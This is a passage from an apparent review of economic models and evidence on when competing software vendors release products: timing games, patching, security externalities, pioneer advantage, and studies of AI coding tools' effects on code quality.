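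The noisy version has no exact equilibrium of this kind, because if both farmers sold at exactly week 4, both would get the reduced price. Teraoka and Hohjo instead spread the sales over a very short interval after that date. Each farmer can then gain at most a tiny amount by changing plan, and that amount approaches zero as the interval shrinks.

The same reasoning gives a rough picture of the software example. In the noisy game where the follower waits for its profit maximum, a follower expects

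[1 − A2(y)]·g1(468),

with g1(468) equal to about 4,290. By calculation, vendor 1 prefers this to releasing first until about 91, and vendor 2 prefers its equivalent until about 92. Vendor 1 can therefore safely wait until just before 92 and then release. If its program fails, vendor 2 waits until 468. In the silent game, the first of the two releases comes at about 96 on average. Visibility thus makes little difference to the average date of the first release here, but it delays the second a great deal.

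It also seems to help both vendors. Vendor 1 would expect about 2,940 instead of 2,585, because neither vendor has to guard against a release it can't see. Some of this gain arises because the noisy game multiplies the follower's costs by the probability that the leader fails, as if a vendor that found the market taken could recover everything it had spent on testing. If the follower pays its costs in any case, the critical date falls from about 92 to about 80, and vendor 1 expects about 2,795, which is still more than in the silent game.

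Results for noisy games are less certain than those for silent ones, because small changes in the rules can change them. In one version of the shooting contest that Saito and Dohi survey, players who fire at the same moment both receive the payoff for firing first. The noisy contest then has infinitely many equilibria, and the theory does not determine which one the players will reach. The silent contest has only one equilibrium under a rule that gives players less when they fire together.

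Real vendors' situations have features of both games. A commercial release is public, so a vendor would normally notice its rival's. Teraoka and Hohjo therefore find the noisy version of their game more interesting for real markets. The silent game fits better when vendors have to commit long in advance, for example by booking a launch or promising a delivery date, and cannot change their plans when the rival releases.

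### What the numbers leave out

The most important gap is in A(t). Its early rise is supposed to reflect the removal of faults, but in the example A(t) depends only on time. Vendor 2 therefore has the same chance of success as vendor 1 at any given date, even though it starts with nearly 50% more faults.

The timing of the rise does not fit the explanation either. By time 150, vendor 1 has an expected 0.004 faults left, but A(t) is only 0.38, and it keeps rising for another 421 time units to just under 0.50. Fewer faults cannot explain this later rise, which makes a lone vendor wait until 468. Something else, such as growing demand, would have to cause it. The large difference between 468 and 131 therefore comes more from the assumed market curve than from anything about software testing.

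This also means that customers in the model do not compare the two programs, so a vendor pays to repair its faults but does not lose sales to a more reliable rival. In Saito and Dohi's sensitivity test, raising the cost of a repair during testing reduces a vendor's expected profit much more than raising the cost of a repair after release. By the start of the range, testers have found about 33 of 34 faults, so almost every repair is made at the testing cost, and too few faults remain for field failures to affect the outcome much. By calculation, doubling the cost of a field failure from 30 to 60 for both vendors moves the start of the range only from 65.7 to about 67.2 and hardly changes vendor 1's mean release time.

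The game also requires the vendors to know a great deal. To calculate its rival's density, a vendor needs its own price, costs and success curve, and its rival's success curve. To find the common range, it also needs the rival's costs and price. Ito and colleagues assume that the vendors know each other's success curves from past experience, which is a strong assumption given that many companies have no figure for their own cost of delay.

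## Does competition always bring releases forward?

In the previous section's release game, a vendor always released earlier than it would have without a rival. The game favors early release because it assumes that the first program to succeed takes the whole market and that the second vendor learns nothing useful from watching the first. When economists relax these assumptions, a rival can also make a vendor wait longer than it would alone. Most of this work is about firms adopting a new technology or launching a new product, but a software release involves the same kind of choice.

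### The reason to go first

*On the diffusion of new technology* (1981) describes the trade-off for two firms deciding when to adopt a technology. The first to adopt takes profits from its rival, but a firm that waits may pay less to adopt. *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981) showed that even identical, fully informed firms adopt one after another if each adoption makes the next one less valuable.

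*The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) sets out the two-firm model with four profit rates. Suppose two vendors sell competing programs and each is preparing a new version. Each earns P0 a month while both sell the old version. When only one has released its new version, that vendor earns PL and the other earns PF. Once both have released, each earns P2. The model's assumptions are that PL > P2 > P0 > PF and that the first release adds more profit than the second (PL − P0 > P2 − PF). Getting the new version ready by date t costs k(t), which falls as t gets later. For software, k(t) could include the cost of faults that reach users.

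Let t be the date of the first release, s the date of the second and r the monthly interest rate. The present value of the leader's profits is

L(t) = [P0·(1 − e^(−rt)) + PL·(e^(−rt) − e^(−rs)) + P2·e^(−rs)]/r − k(t)·e^(−rt),

and the follower's is

F(t) = [P0·(1 − e^(−rt)) + PF·(e^(−rt) − e^(−rs)) + P2·e^(−rs)]/r − k(s)·e^(−rs).

If PL = 14, P2 = 6, P0 = 5 and PF = 3, with an interest rate of 1 percent a month and k(t) = 500·e^(−0.09t), waiting another month saves about 50·e^(−0.09t), partly in interest and partly because the cost falls. Releasing adds 9 a month to the leader's profit (14 − 5), so the leader's best release date is month 19.1, when the saving has fallen to 9. Releasing adds only 3 a month to the follower's profit (6 − 3), so the follower waits until month 31.3.

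| Month of first release | Leader's value, L | Follower's value, F |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 418 | 503 |
| 5 | 468 | 507 |
| 7.4 | 512 | 512 |
| 12 | 562 | 520 |
| 19.1 | 584 | 532 |
| 25 | 575 | 542 |

If the vendors had to fix their dates in advance, as in Reinganum's model, they would release at months 19.1 and 31.3, and the leader would earn more. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies vendors that cannot commit to their dates. If one vendor plans to release at month 19.1, the other would rather release just before it than follow at month 31.3, so the two undercut each other as in the previous section. Here the undercutting stops at month 7.4, when being first is worth no more than being second.

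At a very early date, the leader pays so much to get ready that following is better, but at the leader's preferred date of 19.1, leading is better. The value of leading, L, must therefore overtake the value of following, F, somewhere in between. In the example, preemption brings the first release forward by nearly a year. The leader pays 257 to get ready instead of 90, and each vendor ends up with 512. Each would have had 500 if neither had ever released the new version, so preemption removes most of the gain the new version could have brought.

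*I Don't "Recall"* (2022) applies similar reasoning to testing. Each firm can delay its launch for tests that rule out defects, or launch at once and risk a recall. Competition can lead both firms to skip the tests, even though both would earn more if they had committed to testing. Making recalls more damaging can make firms more inclined to rush, because a failed product might bankrupt the rival, which makes it more attractive to be in the market.

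### When a rival makes waiting more attractive

Preemption depends on a large reward for being alone in the market. Suppose PL in the example is only 9. A vendor whose rival could never release a new version would release its own at month 28.1. But a rival that can release would respond immediately to any release from month 31.3 onwards, so releasing would raise the vendor's profit only from 5 to 6. That gain is too small to justify the cost until month 43.5. If both vendors wait until then, each earns about 558. A vendor that released first before then would earn at most about 552, so neither has a reason to do so.

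Here the rival delays the release by more than fifteen months. Fudenberg and Tirole showed that late, simultaneous adoption is an equilibrium when the gain from preemption is small enough. With these numbers, a race in which the first vendor releases at 17.5 is also an equilibrium. *Innovation in a generalized timing game* (Smirnov and Wait, 2013) reports that Fudenberg and Tirole expected firms to settle on the equilibrium that is better for both.

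A vendor may also wait to learn from its rival's mistakes. Hoppe describes a model in which firms don't know whether an innovation works until one of them tries it. The first firm bears the whole risk, and the second copies the innovation only if it works. Economists call it a second-mover advantage when the firm that moves later earns more.

If PL is again 14 but the new version has only an even chance of raising profits, then by calculation it is better to be second than first at every date. A vendor with no rival able to copy the version would release it at 26.8, but with such a rival the first release comes at 51.2. The leader then expects to earn about 527 and the follower about 528. Both amounts exceed the 512 that each vendor earned when the version was certain to succeed, because the risk of failure has stopped the race. Hoppe finds more generally that a small fall in the chance of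 success can turn a race into a waiting game and leave both firms better off.

Another reason to wait is that the follower can release a better product. In *Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993), the available quality improves steadily, and each firm chooses when to release its one product. If L and F meet before the leader's preferred date, the firms race as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model. If they meet after it, the leader can enter at its preferred date without fear of preemption, because its rival would rather keep developing. The rival later sells a better product and earns more than the leader overall.

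Dutta and colleagues give an example in which this second outcome occurs when buyers differ enough in how much they value quality, but it assumes that everyone buys from one firm or the other. Hoppe reports later work with Lehmann-Grube on a version in which people can decline to buy. In that version, being first is always more profitable if quality improves at no cost, and being second becomes more profitable only when research costs are high. Being able to improve a product by waiting is therefore not enough to create a second-mover advantage.

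Releasing late can be profitable even when the later firm gains no advantage in knowledge or quality. *Don’t Hurry, Be Happy! The Bright Side of Late Product Release* shows that, in a changing market where customers plan ahead, a firm may release after its competitor so that the two compete less fiercely on price.

There is some evidence outside software both that firms move early to preempt rivals and that they can gain by waiting. Hoppe cites a study of American newspapers by Genesove, who found that in towns where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt a new printing press, as one would expect if papers had been adopting partly to preempt each other. She also cites research by Golder and Tellis on 50 markets, where almost half of the pioneers failed and later entrants did better on average. This doesn't show that the pioneers would have gained by waiting, since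 the later entrants may have been stronger to begin with.

### Word of mouth

*Optimal Release Strategy for the Competing Software Vendors Based on Word-of-Mouth Effect* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) models two vendors over two periods. A vendor can sell a limited version in the first period and replace it with the full version in the second, or wait and sell only the full version. An early release brings in money sooner, but its users' word of mouth then affects later sales.

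In this model, early release is more likely under competition than under monopoly, and it becomes more likely as competition intensifies. In most cases, the vendor that expects better word of mouth releases early and the other delays.

A vendor that expects very poor word of mouth may also release early if its rival expects very good word of mouth, though it would never do so as a monopolist. A plausible explanation is that the weaker vendor expects to lose most of the later customers anyway, so it has little reputation to protect and its best chance to sell is in the first period. If so, strong competition may encourage early release by the vendor whose limited version will please its users least.

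When both vendors expect moderately bad word of mouth, the one with the worse prospects may release early while the other waits. If their prospects are similar, both may delay even though both would earn more by releasing early. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leads to a worse result for both. It is the reverse of the preemption race, in which the vendors would gain by agreeing to wait.

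Market growth also favours delay. Suppose that a limited version would earn 100 now but cost the vendor a tenth of its later profits through bad reviews. Delay is more profitable if those later profits would otherwise exceed 1,000, which is more likely the faster the market grows.

### A rivalry over many versions

Software vendors usually release a product more than once. *The timing of version releases* (Borkovsky, 2017) studies two firms that keep improving their products indefinitely. In each four-month period, a firm sets its price, decides whether to release a new version and chooses how much to spend on research. Successful research adds an improvement to the firm's stock, but customers benefit only when the firm releases a version containing it. The firm can therefore save up improvements and choose when to release them. Releasing a version costs money, and some improvements may fail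 when they reach the market.

Borkovsky solves the model numerically, and the results depend heavily on how much buyers' tastes differ. If tastes barely differ, nearly everyone buys the better product, even if it is only slightly better. If they differ a lot, many people stay with their favourite even when the other product has moved ahead. The table shows the gap between the two products, measured in improvements, after thirty periods (ten years). The largest gap the model allows is 20.

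| Differences in buyers' tastes | What the firms do | Leader's expected lead after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Race until one firm gives up | 15.9 |
| Moderate | Race mildly, with periods of truce | 9.8 |
| Large | Truces in one equilibrium; a fightback by the follower in two others | 6.8, or 1.4 and 3.6 |

When tastes barely differ, the firms spend heavily on research and release frequently while they are close together. If one pulls far enough ahead, the other stops investing, and the leader then slows down too. This can happen before either firm has released anything. If the products on sale are equally good but one firm has six unreleased improvements and the other has two, the weaker firm gives up. The stronger firm has about a 43 percent chance of releasing in that period, and the weaker one has about a 4 percent chance. In this model, a competitor speeds up releases only while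 it has a realistic chance of winning.

When customers' tastes differ moderately, the leader can use its stock of improvements as a threat. The follower cuts its research almost to nothing, and in return the leader spends less and waits for a cheap moment to release. If the follower makes another improvement, the leader becomes much more likely to release, which would push the follower further behind. Both gain from this truce, because the leader saves money and the follower loses ground more slowly. Borkovsky also solves a simpler model in which every improvement reaches customers at once, and finds no truces there, so they depend on firms being able to hold improvements back.

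When customers' tastes differ a lot, a firm that falls behind still has enough customers to make catching up worthwhile. In two of the three equilibria that Borkovsky found, both firms spend heavily on research when one has a large lead, and the follower spends more. Both firms expect this, so neither tries to get far ahead.

A higher cost of release sometimes slows releases down, but it can also lead firms to release more often. Followers find it harder to catch up when the cost is higher, so a lead is safer and firms compete harder for it.

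Borkovsky cites the competition between Microsoft's and Netscape's web browsers as a race of this kind. From 1995 to 2001, the two companies released twelve versions between them. By 2001, Microsoft had about 90 percent of the market, and it did not release another version for five years, until Firefox had begun to take users from it. The pattern resembles the model's, but Borkovsky thinks the cause was probably different. Web developers preferred to build for popular browsers, which made those browsers more useful and therefore more popular.

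The model also defines quality as the number of improvements and does not include testing. A firm that releases sooner offers fewer new features, but its software need not have more faults. The results explain how rivalry affects the pace of releases, but they do not show that a faster pace makes each version less reliable.

### What decides the direction

A vendor has a strong reason to hurry if the customers it wins will stay after its rival arrives. In an example from Smirnov and Wait, the first firm eventually keeps half the market if the second enters immediately, about 70 percent if it has one unit of time alone, and about 82 percent if it has two. Dutta and colleagues also list customer lock-in among the conditions that produce a race. But easy switching doesn't always remove the pressure. Borkovsky's fiercest races occur when buyers readily move to the better product, because a firm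 that falls slightly behind may then give up.

Waiting to improve a product helps a vendor only if buyers can tell that it is better. If they can't judge reliability before buying, a vendor that tests for longer loses early sales and gains few later. Word of mouth can change this by informing later buyers, although a vendor with little hope of good reviews may still rush. The best time to release also depends on the gap in quality between competing products. Feng, Jiang and Liu, in *Quality, Pricing, and Release Time*, examine a newcomer to a market for software sold as an online service. If its product is much worse than the established one, the newcomer should release at once, but if the gap is small it should wait. In *Don’t Hurry, Be Happy! The Bright Side of Late Product Release*, a very large gap makes both firms rush, while a somewhat smaller one may lead the firm with the better product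 to release late.

Fast market growth favours delay when most future customers will choose for themselves based on reviews. It probably favours early release when new customers follow existing ones, as they did with browsers, because an early lead then attracts a share of all later growth.

The effect of seeing a rival's progress is the hardest to predict. In the numerical case with PL = 14, the first release comes at month 19.1 when vendors commit to dates in advance, but at month 7.4 when they can watch and respond to each other. In the previous section's software example, seeing a rival's progress hardly changed the average date of the first release. Doubt about a rival can reduce the pressure to release early. Hoppe cites work by Hendricks showing that firms tend to make the first move later when they are unsure of each other's ability to innovate.

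Firms can also delay releases because they can see each other's progress. Borkovsky's truces rely on each firm knowing how many unreleased improvements the other has, since the leader has to notice when the follower makes another one. He argues that this assumption is reasonable for software, where companies often announce progress before a release. He leaves open what happens when firms can only guess at each other's unreleased improvements until a new version appears.

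## Is an early release bad for users?

An early release gives users a program with more faults, but they get it sooner. They may be better off overall, especially if the vendor can repair faults after release. A release that comes too early to minimize the vendor's costs is not necessarily too early for society, because the best release time for society may be earlier than the vendor's.

### One patch for every copy

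A patch is an update that repairs a program people already use. It costs the vendor about the same whether the program has a hundred users or a hundred million, because copies cost almost nothing. A carmaker, by contrast, has to repair each car. *Sell First Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) bases a model on this difference, in which a vendor chooses when to release its product and how much to spend on fixing it afterwards. Both choices affect sales.

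A simplified example uses the program from the earlier sections, with 34 faults and a detection rate of 0.06, and leaves out the cost of testers and repairs. It assumes that each customer loses 0.05 for every unit of delay and 0.25 for every fault in the program at release. Customers will pay that much less, so the vendor bears these losses too. The vendor can spend 1,000 to set up a patching team that repairs faults quickly enough to cut each customer's loss per fault to 0.05.

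| | Best release time | Faults at release | Customer's loss from delay | Customer's loss from faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without patching | 38.7 | 3.3 | 1.94 | 0.83 | 2.77 |
| With patching | 11.9 | 16.7 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 1.43 |

Patching makes each fault less harmful, so the vendor stops testing sooner. Each customer loses as much from faults as before but gets the program about 27 time units earlier, for an overall gain of 1.34. The patching team pays for itself once the vendor has about 750 customers. With fewer customers, the vendor does better to test until time 38.7.

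If the vendor had to repair every copy separately, its costs would grow with the number of customers just as the benefits do, so the size of the market wouldn't matter. Arora and colleagues draw the same contrast between software and physical goods.

### Why a monopolist may release too late

*Sell First, Fix Later*, the 2006 journal version of the paper, reports that a monopolist releases software later and with fewer bugs than is socially optimal. The monopolist appears to wait longer because its market is smaller. It charges a price that some people won't pay, so it has fewer customers than the program could usefully serve, and therefore less reason to release early and patch.

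Suppose that 1,000 people in the example would use the program if it were free. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a monopolist with no copying costs earns the most by selling to 500 of them. Patching would save those 500 customers about 671 in total, less than the 1,000 it costs, so the monopolist tests until 38.7. Patching would save all 1,000 people about 1,341, which is more than it costs, so society would do better with a release at 11.9, even though the program would have five times as many faults.

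The 2003 version also covers competition between two vendors. The vendor whose product offers customers more value always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but it invests more in patching. Because its customers get earlier use and better support, the number of bugs on release day is a poor measure of what they receive.

If a monopolist would release too late, pressure from a rival may bring the release closer to the best date for society. But a comparison with a monopolist can't show whether competition makes the release too early. The results also assume that customers can recognise a faulty product and pay less for it, and that patches prevent much of the harm.

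### Testing that continues after release

A vendor whose testers keep working after release should release earlier. In *Postrelease Testing and Software Release Policy for Enterprise-Level Systems*, Jiang, Sarkar and Jacob find that custom-built business software released this way has more undetected bugs at release, but has fewer failures in the field and is more reliable throughout its life.

The numerical example from Roy and Bagchi helps explain how both can be true. If testing stops at release, at time 23.6, users are left to find about 155 bugs. If the program is released at 16.7 and tested until 34.7, it has about 311 bugs at release. But testers find bugs two and a half times as fast as users do, so they find most of them first. By calculation, users run into about 82 bugs before testing ends and about 25 afterwards, or about 107 in all.

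A cautious customer could also wait. By time 23.6, the program released early has about 118 bugs left, compared with 155 if the vendor had held it back until then.

However, this comparison is with a vendor that stops testing when it releases. If the vendor kept testing and held the product back until time 41.9, users would face only 25 bugs. Whether users are better off with 107 failures and an earlier product or with 25 failures and a long wait depends on how much harm each failure does.

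These figures also leave out the cost of patches, as do Saxena and colleagues two decades later. Both models assume that bugs are fixed instantly, as the Goel–Okumoto model does.

### When users report the faults

August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, assume that only users find faults after release. The more people use the program and report errors, the faster faults are found. But reports cost money to handle, which can favour delay rather than an earlier release. Staff have to interpret each report, try to reproduce the error and check whether it has already been reported. One study they cite found that recognising a duplicate can take more than twenty minutes.

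The vendor also loses goodwill for as long as people use a faulty program. If that loss is large compared with the cost of handling reports, the vendor does better to release earlier when users report more faults, because each fault then does harm for less time. If the loss is relatively small and users find few faults compared with the vendor's testers, more reporting can instead favour a later release, because it adds to the expensive user reports that the vendor could avoid by finding the faults itself.

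In one numerical example, a user's report costs 120 times as much to process as a tester's, and the best release time is later when users report more. If the potential market is twice as large, more reporting makes it earlier instead. These effects are small, moving the best release time by at most about 5 percent.

Users can also help find faults before release if the vendor gives some of them a test version. If the program has few faults and reports are cheap to process, a larger test group is a reason to release later, because the vendor gains from using those testers for longer.

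August and Niculescu see iOS 5, Apple's phone operating system, as a case that fits early release. It had flaws that drained batteries, but Apple had a reputation to protect and many users likely to report problems. But the best release time in their model is the one that maximises the vendor's profit, so users' losses affect it only when they reduce the vendor's sales or goodwill.

### When patches don't prevent the harm

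A patch protects only the people who install it. Choi, Fershtman and Gandal point out in *Internet Security, Vulnerability Disclosure, and Software Provision* (2005) that the Slammer, Blaster and Sobig.F worms of 2003 exploited flaws that Microsoft had already patched. Slammer appeared six months after the flaw it exploited became public and infected 90 percent of unprotected computers within ten minutes. Government Technology reports that too few people had installed the relevant patch when the Code Red worm spread to homes, companies and the White House website.

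Installing a patch can mean shutting down a system and checking that other programs still work, so many people put it off. In the example with the patching team, releasing at 11.9 is better for customers than releasing at 38.7 only if at least about 60 percent install the patches, even before counting the team's cost. If only 30 percent do, the average customer loses 3.76 instead of 2.77. *The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security* likewise finds that patches benefit society as long as customers' installation costs, the vendor's development costs, or both are low.

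A patch can also help attackers, who can study it to find the flaw it repairs. Choi and colleagues assume that an attack becomes certain once the vendor releases a patch. The expected damage to an unpatched user is then N·θ·D, where N is the share of people who use the program without the patch, D is the greatest possible damage, and θ, between 0 and 1, measures how badly this user would suffer. Damage rises with N because hackers work harder when they have more targets. A user installs the patch only if this damage exceeds c, the cost of installing it.

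Suppose that everyone buys the program and that θ is spread evenly across users. The people who don't install the patch are those with θ below some threshold, so the threshold equals N. At the threshold, N²·D = c, which gives

N = √(c/D).

Even if installing the patch costs only a hundredth of the greatest possible damage, a tenth of users will not install it. Each of them makes an attack more worthwhile, which increases the risk to the others.

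Choi and colleagues conclude that a monopolist invests too little in security, whereas Arora and colleagues conclude that a monopolist releases software with too few bugs. One reason for the difference is that security costs money but takes no time in Choi and colleagues' model, so improving it doesn't keep users waiting. Another is that the customers who value the program most also suffer most from attacks, while the price depends on the customer who is only just willing to buy. If removing a flaw is worth 10 to that customer and 30 to the average one, the vendor can raise its price by only 10.

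Some harm also can't be undone, since a patch can't recover data that thieves have already copied. In *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026) study bug bounties, which vendors pay to outsiders who privately report security flaws. In their model, a workable bounty programme favours earlier release because it makes an honest hacker more likely to find a severe flaw before a criminal does. They caution that this applies in practice only if the vendor can process the reports and deploy repairs safely. Until the vendor fixes a flaw, users may not know that they are exposed, because the hackers who reported it have agreed to keep it private.

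Finally, according to *Market failure of secure software*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University, customers can't reward security with their money because they can't measure it. If customers in the patching example didn't notice faults, they wouldn't pay less for a faulty program, so the vendor would have no reason to test and would release at once with all 34 faults.

### When the vendor pays only part of the cost

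In the linear example, where delay costs the vendor 4 per unit and a field failure costs it 30, the vendor does best to release at 38.7, with 3.3 faults.

Now suppose that users lose a further u = 2 for each unit of delay because they have to do without the program. Suppose also that each field failure costs users and bystanders x, which the vendor doesn't pay. The expected number of faults at the social optimum is then

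(c1 + d + u)/[b(c3 + x − c2)].

| Cost of each field failure to others, x | Social optimum | Faults at social optimum | Vendor's release at 38.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.1 | 4.67 | Too late |
| 10 | 38.7 | 3.33 | Socially optimal |
| 30 | 46.2 | 2.12 | Too early |
| 120 | 62.4 | 0.80 | Too early |

The vendor leaves more faults than the social optimum, and so releases too early, when

x/(c3 − c2) > u/(c1 + d).

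The left side compares other people's loss from a fault with what the vendor saves by finding it in testing, and the right side compares users' loss from a unit of delay with the vendor's loss from the same delay. Here the right side is 0.4, so the release is too early if x is more than 10.

When x is 120, the vendor pays a fifth of the full cost of a field failure. By releasing at 38.7 instead of 62.4, it gains about 55, while everyone else loses about 256. A release at 62.4 would not be too early, even though it would come before the vendor's cost minimum of 65.5.

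Vendors bear some of the cost of security flaws. Choi and colleagues cite a study by Wattal and Telang of 114 announcements of such flaws, in which the vendor lost 0.76 percent of its market value on average. But that loss falls on the vendor's shareholders, and we can't tell from it what share of the total harm the vendor bears.

In the formula, a vendor that pays a larger share of that harm releases later if nothing else changes. But when a vendor changes how it sells its software, several things can change at once. *Patching the Cloud* compares software that customers run themselves with software that the vendor runs as an online service. The online vendor bears more of the cost of defects, yet its best policy is to release earlier, with more defects, and to patch a smaller proportion of them. It also earns a larger profit, which may make each week of delay more expensive.

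A rival can raise the vendor's delay cost more than society's. If a late release sends customers to the rival, the vendor loses their money, but the rival gains it and the customers still get a program. Suppose the fear of losing these sales raises the vendor's delay cost from 4 to 6 and the social optimum does not move. If faults harm only the vendor, its release moves from 38.7 to 33.1, which is the social optimum. If the delay cost rises to 9, the vendor releases at 27.2, which is too early even though it pays for every fault. When x is 120, the release is already about 24 units too early without a rival, and any competitive pressure widens the gap.

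## What does the evidence from software markets show?

The delay costs in the earlier examples are invented. The models describe real vendors only if lateness is expensive and releasing first gives a vendor an advantage. If both are true, most of the models predict that vendors with rivals will release sooner, and often with more faults. Researchers have tested the two premises with share prices and market shares. The prediction is harder to test, because researchers have to count the faults in a product on the day it goes on sale.

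### What a missed date costs

Hendricks and Singhal (1997), in *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm*, examined 101 firms that had announced that a new product would miss its promised date. Around the announcement, the firms lost an average of 5.25 percent of their market value, or $119.3 million in 1991 dollars, relative to what would otherwise have been expected. A firm's size, its diversification and the competitiveness of its industry all helped to predict the change.

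Software companies may be especially exposed to the cost of delay. In an article from Georgia Tech, Singhal points to their short product lives, intense competition and fast-growing demand. Singhal also says that a delay is harmful at any stage of a product's development.

These losses support the first premise, but they don't measure the delay cost, d, in the models, because d is a loss per unit of time and 5.25 percent is a loss per announcement. *Event studies on the market value effects of new product introduction delays* (Mitchell, 2023) lists technical setbacks and quality problems among the causes of delays, along with deliberate postponement to protect sales of an older product. Investors who hear that a product is late may therefore conclude that it has problems, and the share price would then fall even if every customer were happy to wait. The firms had also promised a date, so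 part of the loss may be a reaction to the broken promise.

The figure is still about seven times the average loss to vendors from the announcements of security flaws mentioned in the previous section. The samples differ, and one bad product can lead to many such announcements. But a manager who watches the share price has reason to fear a missed date more than any single flaw.

### Does the first product win?

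Early research found that the first firm to enter a market gained a large advantage in market share. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) reviews this research, including a 1986 study by Urban and colleagues in which the second firm to enter a market obtained 71 percent of the pioneer's share and the third obtained 58 percent. With three brands, the pioneer would therefore have 1/(1 + 0.71 + 0.58), or about 44 percent of the market. Studies using another large database of businesses found that pioneers had an average share of 29 percent.

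Golder and Tellis objected that these databases included only surviving firms, so pioneers that went bankrupt were missing. Successful latecomers could also describe themselves as pioneers. In one database, 52 percent of firms called themselves pioneers. Golder and Tellis reconstructed the history of 50 product categories from books and periodicals, preferring accounts written when each market was new. The table gives their results for the 36 categories in their main samples. An early leader is the firm that had the largest share when the market began to grow.

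| | Failed | Average market share | Leading the market when studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pioneers | 47% | 10% | 11% |
| Surviving pioneers | – | 19% | 21% |
| Early leaders | 8% | 28% | More than half |

Leaving out the failures nearly doubles the pioneers' average market share, from 10 to 19 percent. The early leaders did much better, and they entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers. But that comparison is also biased, because Golder and Tellis chose early leaders that had already succeeded, so one would expect few of them to fail.

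Some pioneers in computing markets lost their lead. MITS sold the first personal computer in 1975, but IBM, which entered in 1981, became the leader. Pioneers also failed more often in durable goods (67 percent) than in nondurable ones (28 percent), which Golder and Tellis attribute to faster technological change. If they are right, software pioneers may also struggle to keep their lead.

However, most of the 50 categories were goods such as razors, soup and tyres, and the gaps between entrants were usually years. A vendor that enters 13 years after its rival can use a different generation of technology, but after only two months it would be selling nearly the same product. The study is good evidence against the assumption that the first product takes the market and keeps it, but it doesn't measure the value of a two-month lead, which release decisions usually depend on.

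### Rivals and the speed of patches

How fast vendors repair security flaws is one way to see how rivals affect software quality. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) estimates how a vendor's time to patch changes when more vendors' products contain the same flaw. This was possible because the number of affected vendors varies from flaw to flaw.

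The study measured two effects separately and found that both made vendors patch faster. The direct effect comes from vendors in the same market, whose customers can compare how quickly each one responds. The indirect effect comes from vendors in other markets, because a patch from any of them can reveal the flaw to attackers and leave everyone else's users exposed.

*Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), an earlier version of the work, reports that competition brought a patch forward by 52 days on average, and that the threat of disclosure by another affected vendor brought it forward by about 24 days. A vendor with 10 percent higher sales of the product patched about 2.5 days sooner.

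So competition improved quality, but only after release. A vendor may release early and spend more on patches, as in the model from *Sell First, Fix Later*, so these results don't show whether the products had more faults at release.

Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, reaches a different conclusion about patches. Jo studied web browsers, which are free to users and earn money mainly from search engines that pay for traffic. Vendors in such a market compete on quality instead of price. In Jo's model, n vendors choose how much security to provide, and each one's choice in equilibrium is proportional to

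√(n − 1)/n.

This is 0 for a monopolist, whose users have no other vendor to switch to. It rises to 0.5 with two vendors, then falls to 0.43 with four and 0.33 with eight, because each vendor has a smaller share of users to win.

The data cover 586 browser flaws from 2007 to 2016. Vendors took about 100 days on average to patch them, and about 5 days less when the market had one vendor fewer. This evidence is limited because the number of vendors stayed between four and eight and changed only over time. Other changes in the same years could have produced the difference, despite Jo's control for a general trend. About three-quarters of the flaws were in one browser, Internet Explorer.

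Jo also concludes that very dominant vendors patch more slowly, but bases this on a coefficient that describes a market with no vendors. At the sample's average of 6.8 vendors, one set of Jo's estimates implies that a vendor with at least 40 percent of the market would patch about 18 days sooner than the others. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether dominant vendors patch faster or slower.

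The two studies may be compatible. Arora and colleagues looked at many kinds of software from 2000 to 2003, while Jo looked at one crowded market. A first rival could make a vendor much more careful and a seventh could make it slightly less careful, as in Jo's formula.

### Haste and faults

If rivals do make vendors hurry, the vendors may get more done but do it less well. Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019) reviewed 102 papers, chosen from more than 5,000 sources, in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*. Most of the high-quality studies found this pattern in people working under time pressure. The damage showed up most often during quality assurance, the stage that includes testing.

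Kuutila and colleagues find that the effect of time pressure depends on people's knowledge, and that tight deadlines do more harm to algorithmic tasks. They also describe accounting research in which time pressure improved professionals' work but worsened students' work. A moderate shortage of time can help by discouraging engineers from adding unnecessary features.

The release models include only part of the effect of hurrying. In those models, hurrying shortens testing but doesn't change a, the number of faults in the program when testing starts. Rushed programmers may also introduce more faults, which would raise a. A developer that can move its release date can respond by testing for longer. If the date is fixed, a program that starts testing with a fifth more faults will leave users with a fifth more.

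When AI tools help developers write code much faster but not test it any faster, the quality of the code can suffer. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, the Cursor projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected without it, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from static analysis, in which a program checks code for likely problems without running it, rose by 30 percent and stayed high, and the code became 41 percent more complex. He and colleagues also found that the added warnings and complexity slowed later work.

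*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that write and submit changes on their own. Warnings rose by about 18 percent and complexity by about 39 percent, and both increases lasted even where the gain in speed faded. GitHub Copilot, an older tool, had smaller effects. After its introduction, projects in languages it supported added 17.7 percent more lines of code, and their proposed changes needed 2.4 percent more rework, according to *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025). *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracks 302,600 AI-written changes in 6,299 projects to see whether the problems they introduce remain in the latest version, and concludes that AI assistance brings hidden maintenance costs.

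A warning does not mean that the software failed in use, and some of the extra warnings may reflect the extra code. He et al. did find that complexity increased even after they adjusted for development speed. Most of their projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to today's much more capable tools.

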